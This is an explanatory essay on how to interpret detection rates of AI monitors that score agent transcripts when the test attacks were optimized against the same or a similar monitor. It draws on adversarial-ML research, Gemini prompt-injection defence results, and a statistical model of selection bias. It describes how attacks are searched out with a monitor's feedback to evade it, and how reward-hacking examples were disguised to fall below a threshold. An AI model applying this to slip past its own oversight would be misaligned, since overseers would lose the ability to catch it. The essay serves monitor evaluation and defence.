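# What monitor evaluations mean when attacks were optimized against a similar monitor

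## Monitors, their scores, and attacks built with a monitor's feedback

A monitor reads a record of an AI system's behaviour and gives it a suspicion score. Most of the systems that companies monitor this way are agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. AI developers use agents heavily for their own work, including research and training new models. No staff could read everything the agents produce, so a second model reads the records and people look at the ones it flags.

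Large developers now routinely use and test monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring of the company's internal agents. OpenAI tests this system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three ways to learn how a model behaves: fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports the share of transcripts that its monitors flagged in more than a dozen tests. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) points to similar tests in recent system cards (the safety documents that accompany a new model) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind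 and OpenAI.

The results of monitor evaluations matter because AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers run internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). But a monitor's score, however high, applies only to activity the monitor reads. In 2026, internal OpenAI models caused an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's monitors did not catch it because they did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations involved, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

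### From a score to a detection rate

Researchers call the record a transcript. It contains the agent's actions, the resulting outputs, and often the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI monitors full transcripts, including chains of thought, when it develops and uses GPT-6 Astra and similar models internally. Other monitors receive only part of the transcript.

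The monitor is usually a language model with written instructions. In *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026), the instructions call for a single score from 0 to 100 for the whole transcript. A score of 0 means certainty that the agent did nothing suspicious, 100 means certainty that it did something unacceptable, and 50 means complete uncertainty. The instructions suggest treating the score as a probability, but it is not guaranteed to match the actual rate of misbehaviour. Among transcripts that score 70, the share with real misbehaviour might be 5% or 95%, depending on the monitor and on how common misbehaviour is.

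For this reason evaluators do not simply flag everything above 50. They take the threshold from data, by a procedure that *Back to Basics* (2026) sets out formally. Human time is limited, so the evaluators first decide what share of harmless transcripts they can afford to send to a person. Call this share α. They run the monitor on a collection of harmless transcripts and find the score q that no more than a share α of them exceed. From then on the monitor flags a transcript whenever its score s is greater than q. The aim is a monitor that makes

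P(s > q, given that the transcript is harmful)

as large as possible, while

P(s > q, given that the transcript is harmless) ≤ α.

The probability for harmless transcripts is the false positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags at that threshold. When the harmful transcripts are attacks, the other probability is the detection rate, the share of attacks flagged at the same threshold. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Because q comes from the monitor's own scores, only the order in which the monitor ranks transcripts matters. Halving all the scores would also halve the threshold, so the monitor would flag the same transcripts.

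Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 harmless transcripts and can tolerate a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor scores 10 of them above 62, so she sets the threshold at 62. She then runs the monitor on 200 attacks, and 120 score above 62. The detection rate is 120/200, or 60%, and the miss rate is 40%.

The 60% detection rate comes from a sample of 200 attacks, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 0.035. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.068, so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. The false positive rate is uncertain too. With 10 flags in 1,000 harmless transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. At 100,000 harmless transcripts a week, that range corresponds to between 500 and 1,800 false alarms.

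The interval around the 60% shows how far the figure might move if the evaluator independently drew another 200 attacks from the same source in the same way. If many of the 200 are variants of a few originals, the interval is too narrow. It also doesn't account for how the result might change with a different way of making attacks, which might have given 20% or 95%.

Anthropic compared an earlier and a later version of one monitor on the same collections of transcripts, and its figures show how wide that spread can be. Two of the rows mention METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of its staff members red-teamed the monitoring.

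| Transcripts | Flagged by the earlier version | Flagged by the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Internal transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| METR's medium-effort human attacks, counted by strategy | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| METR's best human attack strategy | about 0% | about 0% |
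| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version's detection rate is thus 100% or roughly zero, depending on who made the attacks and how hard they tried. Ordinary traffic substitutes for harmless transcripts here, which is reasonable but imperfect, since flagging a real problem in that traffic would count as a false alarm.

The last row also complicates the comparison between the versions, because the later one flags about three times as much ordinary traffic. Some of its lead on the synthetic transcripts may therefore come from a lower threshold for flagging, not from a better ability to tell harmful from harmless. An evaluator could check this by setting the thresholds so that both versions flag the same share of ordinary traffic, then comparing their detection rates.

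### Why evaluators make their own attacks

There are too few examples of real misbehaviour to test a monitor on. Anthropic's collection included seven internal transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour, and a result of 5 out of 7 has a 95% interval from about 36% to 92%, which fits a mediocre monitor as well as a very good one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for tracking and disclosing such cases, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Developers most need to know how well a monitor works before they deploy a model, but at that stage, as Griffin and colleagues point out, there may be no representative examples at all.

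Known real cases also include only those that somebody noticed, which leaves out the transcripts that would be most useful for a test. Collecting more cases this way would not fix the problem. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that this gives outsiders little information if employees catch only the obvious cases.

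Evaluators write transcripts that contain the kind of harmful action they fear. Attacks written without much effort tend to be easy to catch. If a monitor flags 100% of them, evaluators can't tell whether it is adequate or superb, and they learn little about how well it would catch an agent that tries to avoid notice. They therefore look for harder attacks, usually by using a monitor's feedback to guide the search.

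In outline, a program or a person proposes candidate attacks and a monitor scores them. The search keeps the low-scoring candidates and makes new ones from them, repeating until the scores fall below the threshold or the budget runs out. The monitor's feedback is its scores and any explanations that come with them. The search effort behind each attack is the number of candidates tried or the amount of feedback used.

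Access to a monitor's feedback makes a large difference to how often attacks evade it. Anthropic tested this on a separate monitor that watches its models during training, using examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded. Disguising the examples once brought none of them below the threshold for a severe issue. Disguising them repeatedly, with the monitor's reasoning available between rounds, brought about 40% of them below it. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically adversarial because it does not train its models against that monitor. That is a fair objection about how likely such attacks are in practice, but how reliable the monitor looks on the same underlying examples still depends on whether the test used its feedback.

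### The monitor that helped to make the test

The source monitor is the one whose feedback evaluators used to build or select the attacks. The scored monitor is the one whose detection rate they report. Griffin and colleagues call these the proxy monitor and the target monitor. One monitor can fill both roles, but evaluators often use two, because a search may need thousands of scores and the scored monitor may be slow, expensive or owned by another company. Evaluators who want to compare several monitors on one fixed set of attacks also have to choose a source monitor for that set.

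A held-out monitor is a scored monitor that gave no feedback while the attacks were being built. It may be nearly identical to the source monitor or have almost nothing in common with it, and the meaning of its detection rate depends on how similar the two are.

In the first case, the scored monitor is the source monitor. If the evaluators also use knowledge of how it works, these are adaptive attacks, built against the detector under test. If the search keeps only the attacks that this monitor misses, its detection rate on the finished set will be zero, or close to zero if its scores vary from one reading to the next. This is true for both poor and excellent monitors. The search effort each attack took might distinguish them, but the detection rate doesn't measure it.

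The result is harder to interpret when the scored monitor is similar to the source monitor but not identical to it. The two may run on the same language model, follow similar instructions, or have learned from the same examples. Such similarity is common because, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note, developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Many attacks that one monitor misses will then also get past the other, which researchers call transfer. The scored monitor's detection rate will reflect both its own weaknesses and its similarity to the source monitor, and readers can't tell from the rate how much each contributed.

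An unrelated monitor, such as a small classifier trained on labelled transcripts when the source was a large language model, is less likely to share the source monitor's blind spots. Its detection rate is therefore closer to its rate on attacks selected without any monitor's feedback. The two rates can still differ, because a search can also find attacks that are hard for any detector. Relatedness is a matter of degree, and evaluators seldom know beforehand how closely two monitors are related.

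Suppose the 200 attacks in the worked example came from a search that kept only attacks monitor A missed. Monitor B, which is unrelated to A, flags 120 of them, and monitor C, which runs on the same language model as A, flags 40. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rates are therefore 0% for A, 20% for C and 60% for B. These rates don't show which monitor is best, because they depend on which one the search was run against. If the evaluators had searched against B, B would have scored 0% and A might have scored highest. C may be as good as B and score lower here only because it shares a language model with A and misses many of the same attacks.

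Such evaluations are circular because one of the monitors being compared, or a closely related monitor, shaped the test set. Collecting more attacks by the same procedure does not remove this circularity. With 20,000 attacks, the interval around B's 60% would shrink to less than one percentage point on either side, but the order of the three monitors would depend just as much on the choice of A.

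In machine learning, a standard defence against the analogous problem in training is to keep test data out of the process that produces the system being tested. Anthropic similarly avoids training its models directly against its monitors, and it likens this outer layer of oversight to a held-out test set. When attacks are found by searching with a monitor's feedback, the monitor influences the test data instead of the data influencing the monitor, so holding data back from the monitors' training does not address the problem.

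Anthropic's comparison of its two monitor versions is a real case, though less tidy than A, B and C. On METR's medium-effort attacks, the later version scored 7.5 out of 10 and the earlier one scored 5. According to a note under the figures, the red-teaming consisted mostly of iteration against the earlier version, which makes that version the source monitor and the later one a held-out relative. But according to the same note, the attacks that produced the gap, which beat the earlier version and failed against the later one, did not come from iteration against either. The gap therefore can't be explained simply by attacks having been tuned to the earlier version. Doubts remain because ten strategies are very few and the later version also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic.

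## What a detection rate on transferred attacks estimates

A detection rate covers only the attacks that somebody built. In the example with three monitors, the evaluators searched for attacks against monitor A, and monitor B flagged 60% of the attacks they found. Nobody searched for attacks against B, so the 60% doesn't measure how many B would flag if an attacker did. Researchers in adversarial machine learning have studied this problem for about a decade, mostly on image classifiers. Their standard attack creates an adversarial image by making small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that cause a classifier to mislabel the image.

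### True risk, measured risk and obscurity

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, distinguish a classifier's true risk from the risk that a particular attack reveals. Suppose an attacker may change an image x into any image x′ within a distance ε of it, where ε is small enough that the correct label y stays the same. The loss ℓ is 1 if the classifier mislabels x′ and 0 if it doesn't. The true adversarial risk is

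L = E[ the largest ℓ(x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ],

where E is the average over images. With this loss, L is the share of images for which at least one permitted change fools the classifier. Nobody can compute L exactly for a large network, because that would mean checking every permitted change. Researchers instead run some attack f, which returns one altered image f(x), and they report the surrogate risk

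L̂(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ].

The surrogate risk can't exceed L, because f(x) is itself one of the permitted changes. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the classifier's obscurity to that attack:

obscurity(f) = L − L̂(f).

An adversarial test uses an attack procedure, f, to search for permitted changes to each image that would make the classifier err. The test makes the classifier look safer than it is because it misses the share of images for which such a change exists but f does not find one. A classifier can therefore do well either because few such changes exist or because f is bad at finding them, and the score is the same in both cases. Ordinary test data, by contrast, give an unbiased estimate of a classifier's average error.

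The same frame fits a monitor. In place of the image, take a harmful task t, and in place of the permitted changes, take the set of all transcripts in which an agent carries out t within the rules of the test. The monitor misses a transcript if its score is no higher than the threshold q. Averaging over tasks gives

true miss rate M* = the share of tasks for which at least one permitted transcript scores q or less,

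measured miss rate M(f) = the share of tasks for which the transcript f(t) scores q or less,

obscurity(f) = M* − M(f).

The detection rate is 1 − M(f). Apart from sampling error, it cannot be lower than 1 − M*, the monitor's detection rate against the best attack that exists for each task.

This holds only if every attack in the test is a real attack. For images, the distance limit ensures this. For transcripts, someone must check that the agent still does the harm after a search has rewritten the attack many times. If the rewriting had removed the harm from 20 of 200 attacks, the monitor would be right to let those 20 through, but the evaluators would count them as misses, and the detection rate could fall below 1 − M*.

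For a monitor that reads free text, 1 − M* may well be zero, because the permitted transcripts include every way of wording and ordering the work, and one low-scoring transcript per task is enough to make it zero. The detection rate under adaptive attack with a stated method and budget is usually more useful, so in practice we need to know how a score on transferred attacks relates to that rate.

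### When the transferred score is an upper bound

Let S be a search procedure with a fixed budget. Run with monitor A's feedback, it produces the attacks S_A. Run with monitor B's feedback on the same tasks, it produces S_B. Write M_B and D_B for B's miss rate and detection rate, both at B's usual threshold. Now suppose that the search does at least as well against B when it runs on B as when it runs on A:

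M_B(S_B) ≥ M_B(S_A).

Subtracting each side from 1 reverses the inequality. Adding the limit from the previous section gives

D_B(S_A) ≥ D_B(S_B) ≥ 1 − M*_B.

The term on the left is the detection rate on transferred attacks, so it is an upper bound on the detection rate under adaptive attack. The second inequality always holds for valid attacks. The first depends on the supposition, which is plausible because a search on B uses the scores that determine the outcome, while a search on A uses scores that only resemble them to some degree.

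In the running example, B flagged 60% and C flagged 20%. If the supposition holds for both, B's rate under adaptive attack is between 0% and 60%, and C's is between 0% and 20%. These ranges don't show which monitor has the higher rate under adaptive attack, since B's could be 5% and C's 15%.

Attacks optimized directly against B can be weaker than attacks transferred from A. If B is slow, the evaluators may have time for only 50 candidates per attack against B, compared with 5,000 against A. Even with equal budgets, the direct search can get stuck on attacks that are weaker than the transferred ones. Evaluators can guard against both problems by scoring both sets with B and keeping, for each task, the attack that gets the lower suspicion score from B. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) similarly recommends running many attacks on each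 image and counting the most successful one.

An upper bound is informative when it is low. If B flags 5% of the transferred attacks, the evaluators have a set of working attacks that B misses, and no later experiment can change that. For example, the detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) flagged none of the attacks in a test where they succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests. The attacker had optimized only against the language model's refusals, without using the detector's score. The paper points out that an attacker who did use the score would be at least as strong.

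A high detection rate rules out much less. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that, for images, the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time. A defence claimed to withstand, say, 40% of attacks would therefore usually pass a test using transferred attacks, whether or not the claim was true.

### How far detection fell when the attacker took aim

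The gap between the bound and the true detection rate can be nearly 100 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues examined a detector based on the idea that adversarial images are improbable. It used PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable an image is. Improbability was measured in bits per dimension, and ordinary test images averaged 3.02. With the threshold at 4.68, the detector flagged 1% of ordinary images and 99.7% of adversarial ones.

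The attack in that test was optimized only to fool the classifier. Uesato and colleagues then changed its objective to also favor images to which PixelCNN assigned high probability, and the attack easily found images that met both goals. PixelCNN assigned these images higher probability than the ordinary images they came from, and the detector caught 0% of them at the same threshold. The detector had not changed, so the entire difference of 99.7 percentage points came from its obscurity to the earlier attack.

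The second case from Uesato and colleagues involves transfer in the strict sense. They tested a denoiser, a network that cleans an image before a classifier labels it, which had won a public competition against more than 100 attackers who did not know what defence they faced. Its designers had tested it with attacks built on the same classifier without the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues replicated that test, the defended classifier kept 75% accuracy. (Accuracy here is the share of attacks that fail, so it corresponds to the detection rate.) When they attacked the denoiser and classifier as one network, accuracy fell to 0%. The transferred attacks revealed almost nothing about the target's weakness even though the source and target shared an entire classifier, so a close relationship between two systems does not by itself make the bound tight.

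Some systems score about as well when tested with a different attack. One network had 47% accuracy under a standard direct attack after adversarial training, which means training a network on attacks built against it as it learns. Uesato and colleagues had not expected the standard attack to miss weaknesses in this network, but they checked with another attack that worked on a different principle. Accuracy was 51%, so the new attack was slightly weaker, and it succeeded where the standard one had failed on only 0.2% of images. They rightly call this far from conclusive, since two attacks can miss the same weaknesses. Still, it is the result one would expect if the network's true accuracy under attack were close to 47%, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the figure either.

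These cases come from a handful of defences. A year earlier, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. One did not know that a detector existed, another knew everything about it, and a third knew how it was trained but had no access to the trained detector. All ten detectors failed against the attacker with full knowledge, although a few forced that attacker to make larger changes to the image. Six were much less effective than their designers had reported even against the attacker who did not know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a better attack than the original tests had.

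One of the ten detectors was a network retrained to put adversarial images in a class of their own. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but an attacker with full knowledge of it succeeded every time. Evading it increased the average change to the image by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26 on the distance scale that Carlini and Wagner used. A detection rate alone doesn't measure this increase, so a detector whose rate falls to 0% might still force attackers to change images much more than this one did.

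### When the direct search gets stuck

Most of these attacks use gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error, and the attack takes many small steps in that direction. Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves the attacker without useful gradients even though adversarial images still exist. The attack then fails, and the evaluators record the failure as robustness. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can cause this. The defence may include a step with no meaningful gradient, such as rounding, add randomness so that each gradient describes only one random draw, or run so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

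"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examines nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training and held up as claimed, though one was claimed to reach only about 15% accuracy under attack.

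One of the broken defences is a counterexample to the upper bound. It combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, which replaces the brightness of each pixel with a string of ones and zeros. The defence kept 80% accuracy under its designers' own direct attack, but only 67% under attacks transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network. The transferred attacks were stronger than the direct one, so 67% was 13 points too low to be an upper bound on accuracy under the direct attack. Athalye and colleagues then used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate gradients, and this more competent direct attack cut accuracy to 30%, so the upper bound held again.

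A transferred attack that beats a direct one is therefore a sign that the direct attack may be flawed. So is random guessing that finds adversarial images where gradient search finds none. But a flawed attack doesn't always show either sign. Carlini and Wagner's first direct attack on a detector that used random dropout (switching off parts of the network at random) was detected 60% of the time. The detector had caught 75% on digits when the attack ignored it, so the direct attack did better, as expected. After they rewrote the attack's objective, it succeeded 98% of the time, though it had to change the digits almost enough for a person to see.

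By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often published defences fail. But it does show that a defence can pass a test called adaptive and still rely heavily on obscurity. Many of the original evaluations reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

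One of the thirteen was a detector that added random noise to an image and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted more than they would for an ordinary image. Its designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the usual attacks produce images about which the classifier is either unusually confident or unusually undecided, and that the detector was relying on this. They built adversarial images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Detection fell to 17%, or to 10% for a version of the detector that used more computation. After one more refinement to the attack, detection fell to 0%, below the detector's false positive rate.

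Another of the thirteen defenses shows that two tests can both overstate robustness. Its designers built it to destroy gradients, and they also tested it with attacks transferred from an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest attack possible without access to the network's internals. They reported 50% accuracy for the version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using a gradient estimated by averaging over 20,000 random variations of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

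A search against a language-model monitor often uses no gradients, because it works by rewriting text and checking the score, but it can stall for reasons similar to those that stall a gradient-based search. If the monitor gives nearly every attempt a score of 95, the search can't tell which changes help, even if some very different attempt would score 10. If the monitor's score for the same text varies between readings, the search may keep candidates that scored low by chance. In both cases, a transferred attack might get further than a direct one.

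### Fixed and adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent comparison is *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model will read, such as an email or a calendar entry. Shi, Lin and colleagues tested eight defences for Google's Gemini 2.0. They used three automated methods to search for attacks, first on the undefended model and then on the model with each defence in place. Four of the defences are detectors, so they are the closest to monitors. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack worked and the detector missed it, for the most successful method.

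| Detector | Attacks built without the detector | Attacks built against the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text, set to 1% false positives | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| The model's own review of the exchange | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the outside material and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Transferred attacks did better than direct ones against two of the four detectors, so the upper bound fails in half of this small sample. The gap is widest when one search method was used against the classifier that reads outside material, where transferred attacks succeeded 68.2% of the time and direct ones 5.0%. The best direct attack came after about 115,000 queries and the best transferred one after about 58,000, so lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence gave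 the search a poor signal to follow, much as masked gradients do. They also found that the score guiding this search method did not reliably predict whether an attack would work.

The other four defences altered the prompt instead of flagging anything, and for all of them the best direct attack beat the best transferred one. Across all 24 combinations of defence and search method, direct attacks did at least as well as transferred ones in 16. This suggests that the upper bound tends to hold, but not always, which is a reason to run both kinds of attack.

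The last detector in the table let through at most 3% of direct attacks. This may be because it never reads the material that the attacker planted, so the attacker can't address it directly. Shi and colleagues caution that their scenarios involved a single harmful action and that detectors of this kind may do worse on longer attacks.

The same work shows how a fixed test can mislead when a developer moves to a new model. Shi and colleagues collected 1,799 prompts with attacks tuned on Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on that model. On Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks, they succeeded 18% of the time. Attacks tuned directly on Gemini 2.5 then reached success rates of up to 94.6%, so the 18% was a very loose lower bound on the success rate an attacker could reach. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the 94.6% comes from one scenario and one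 search method, and another method failed completely in that scenario. The training also helped somewhat, because every search method did worse on 2.5 than on 2.0 in the two scenarios reported for both models.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on two small open models in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They averaged the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence. On one model, this average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on the other it rose by 11.5 points. Part of the rise may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Their own defence, which trains the model to check each action against the user's request, kept the success rate of all six adaptive attacks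 below 10%. That is at most three successes in 40 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%, and so far the figure comes only from the defence's designers.

Other kinds of detectors show the same pattern. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) reports that once the attack adapted, an audit's chance of ranking a random bad case above a random good one fell from 0.978 to 0.560, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

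In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences against adversarial patches, which are printed or pasted patterns that hide a person from an object detector. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences but left one, called PAD, largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's complicated model, which makes its gradients hard to optimize. A better search might therefore overcome PAD's resistance. They give a different explanation for the resistance of two other defences, which look for features that a patch needs in order to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the network. An attacker who suppresses those features also weakens the patch. This kind of resistance should last longer, because a patch found by a better search would still need those features.

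Even a well-made direct attack measures risk only for the kinds of changes it is allowed to make. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked their own image detector directly with three methods, two of which had not been used in its training. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught about 21.5% of the attacks from each method, on the same kind of small colour images used to test the PixelCNN detector. All three methods limited how much any single pixel could change. A fourth method limited the total change to the image instead, and the detector caught only 1.4% of its attacks, compared with the 1% that flagging images at random would have caught. Rules about what an attack may contain play the same role in a monitor evaluation as these limits, and the detection rate can depend on them as much as on the search for attacks.

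Some researchers now require adaptive testing before they report a figure. All the figures in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) come from attackers who know the defence they face, except those for one defence, identified in the paper, that the budget was too small to test this way.

### Attackers who cannot reach the monitor

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) makes a serious case that transferred attacks are the right test. It argues that attackers with full knowledge are mostly an academic invention, and that a more ordinary attacker has publicly available models and known attack methods but can't train a model or query the target many times. Its examples are authentication and malware detection, where a failed attempt gets the attacker caught. The detection rate under adaptive attack doesn't measure how well a monitor would detect attacks from such an attacker.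 Preparing for the wrong attacker also lowers accuracy. The best network trained to withstand full-knowledge attacks had 63% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 36% under the strongest transferred attack. The paper's own network, trained on transferred attacks, had about 79% and 62%.

On this view, the denoiser's 75% was a fair forecast of how it would do against people who didn't know it was there, and the competition results confirmed this.

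Whether the argument carries over to monitors depends on its assumptions. The first is that the attacker can't obtain a close substitute for the detector. Carlini and Wagner's third attacker had only a substitute trained by the same method on different data. Attacks built on it succeeded 98% of the time against the retrained network described above, although they needed changes more than twice as large as the direct attacks did. A monitored agent that runs on the same model as the monitor may have a similar substitute without training anything, but it would still lack the monitor's instructions and threshold. How useful such a substitute is depends on why attacks transfer, which the evidence on shared weaknesses addresses.

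The assumption about repeated queries is weak for public products. Shi and colleagues built highly successful attacks on the undefended Gemini 2.0 for less than $10 each. The assumption is stronger for a monitor inside a company, since an agent normally doesn't see its own suspicion score. The agent may still get feedback, for instance if it can tell when the monitor blocks its actions, or if the monitor's verdicts influence training. The threat of getting caught deters an attacker only if somebody reads the flagged transcript and recognises the attack among the false alarms.

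Athalye and colleagues reject most assumptions of secrecy. They think a credible test should at least let the attacker know the system's design and training method and send it queries. That standard is sensible for a defence that its designers publish and others will copy, but less obviously right for one company's internal monitor, where the developer can find out who has access and what an agent can observe.

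Even if all the assumptions hold, attacks built on a single source monitor are weak evidence for the claim. Sitawarin and colleagues used 24 public models and 11 attack methods and reported accuracy against the worst combination, because a real attacker would choose the source that worked best. B's 60% comes from one source and one search, so it describes performance against an attacker who uses monitor A, or something much like it, with about the same effort. An attacker with a better substitute would get more attacks past B, even without querying it.

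## Why the monitor used to build the attacks scores worse than its equals

In the running example, monitor A flagged none of the 200 attacks, C flagged 20% and B flagged 60%. The evaluators kept only attacks that A missed. That selection alone could produce all three figures even if the monitors were equally good, as a simple statistical model shows.

### Keeping the lowest of n

Suppose a search program generates n candidate attacks for each task and keeps the one that the source monitor scores lowest. Let X be the source monitor's score for a candidate and Y another monitor's score for the same candidate, both rescaled so that the candidates' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rescaling doesn't change which transcripts a monitor flags, because the threshold is rescaled too. Assume X and Y are jointly normal with correlation ρ. At ρ = 1 the two monitors give each candidate the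 same score, and at ρ = 0 one monitor's score carries no information about the other's.

Under this assumption, Y has a part that follows X and a part that doesn't:

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of X. The search chooses by X alone, so Z still averages 0 among the attacks it keeps. Let c(n) be the average of the largest of n independent standard normal draws. By symmetry, the lowest of n averages −c(n). For the kept attacks, therefore,

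average of X = −c(n),

average of Y = −ρ·c(n).

With 100 candidates, c(n) is about 2.51, so keeping the lowest-scoring candidate lowers the source monitor's average score by about 2.51 standard deviations. It lowers the average by about 1.25 standard deviations for a monitor with ρ = 0.5, and not at all for a monitor with ρ = 0.

The source monitor's lower score is a case of regression to the mean. Students with the worst marks on Monday's exam will, on average, do somewhat better on Tuesday's, even without any teaching in between, because their low marks were partly due to things specific to Monday's exam. Similarly, attacks that get extremely innocent scores from the source monitor will, on average, get less innocent scores from any other monitor. An evaluator who sees a held-out monitor catch many of these attacks may think it is a better monitor, when regression to the mean would have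 produced the same result without any improvement.

To get from average scores to detection rates, suppose that both monitors flag 90% of unselected attacks at the same false positive rate. On the rescaled scores, their threshold q is −1.28. The source monitor flags a kept attack only if it would have flagged all 100 candidates, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. For the other monitor, take a kept attack that scored x on the source monitor. The chance that the other monitor flags it is

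Φ( (ρx − q) / √(1 − ρ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging this over the possible values of x gives the rates below.

| Correlation with the source monitor | Unselected attacks flagged | Attacks flagged after keeping the lowest of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the source monitor itself) | 90% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 51% |
| 0 | 90% | 90% |

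All the monitors in the table catch unselected attacks equally well, so the ranking in the last column reflects only how much each differs from the source monitor. In the running example, if A, B and C each caught 90% of unselected attacks, correlations with A of roughly 0.76 for C and 0.42 for B would produce C's 20% and B's 60%.

An effect this large can easily hide differences in quality between monitors. Suppose a developer improves the monitor with ρ = 0.9 until it catches 99% of unselected attacks. It would then catch about 56% of the selected ones. An unrelated monitor that catches 90% of unselected attacks would also catch 90% of the selected ones. Anyone choosing between the two by their scores on the selected attacks would pick the worse monitor, which misses ten times as many unselected attacks.

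The model is crude, and its numbers are only illustrative. The relevant ρ is the correlation between the monitors' scores across competing attempts at the same task. Two monitors may both score stealing a password as more suspicious than editing a log file, which raises their correlation over all transcripts, yet rank 100 ways of stealing the password differently. The normal distribution may also describe extreme scores poorly. Monitors with only a moderate overall correlation might both miss the same small class of attacks. A search that found this class would defeat both, so the table would be too optimistic about the held-out monitor. Real searches also learn from feedback instead of drawing 100 independent candidates. The next section covers what determines ρ between real models, and a later one covers how the effect grows with search effort.

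### Luck in the scores and stable blind spots

When a monitor's scores vary between readings, a search that keeps low-scoring attacks will favour those that scored low by chance. Evaluators can remove this part of the selection effect by scoring the finished attacks again, and they can use the same model to see how much they gain.

The source monitor's score is X = T + e, where T is the transcript's average over many readings and e is the variation between readings. The share of the variance of X that comes from T is r. If the variation is independent between readings, two readings of the same transcript have a correlation of r. A fresh reading by the source monitor therefore behaves like a reading by an equally good held-out monitor with ρ = r. On a fresh reading, the average score of the kept attacks rises from −c(n) to −r·c(n). The remaining shortfall comes from stable blind spots, which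 are features of an attack that the monitor underrates on every reading.

If r = 0.9, the source monitor would flag 4% of the attacks on fresh scores instead of 0.003% (see the table). Re-scoring takes little compute and corrects a bias, but it still leaves the source monitor far behind an equally good monitor with ρ = 0.5, which flags 51%. If the source monitor gives an attack the same score every time, r = 1 and re-scoring changes nothing.

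Nor can re-scoring put the source monitor ahead of an equal. Suppose another monitor is equally noisy, and write κ for the correlation between the two monitors' stable parts. The correlation between single readings is then ρ = rκ, which is at most r. After re-scoring, the source monitor's average is still lower than the other's by

(r − ρ)·c(n) = r(1 − κ)·c(n).

This gap disappears only when κ = 1, meaning the two monitors have the same blind spots. Evaluators can estimate r by having the monitor score a batch of unselected candidates twice, and ρ by having both monitors score the same batch.

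### Questions written to beat a model

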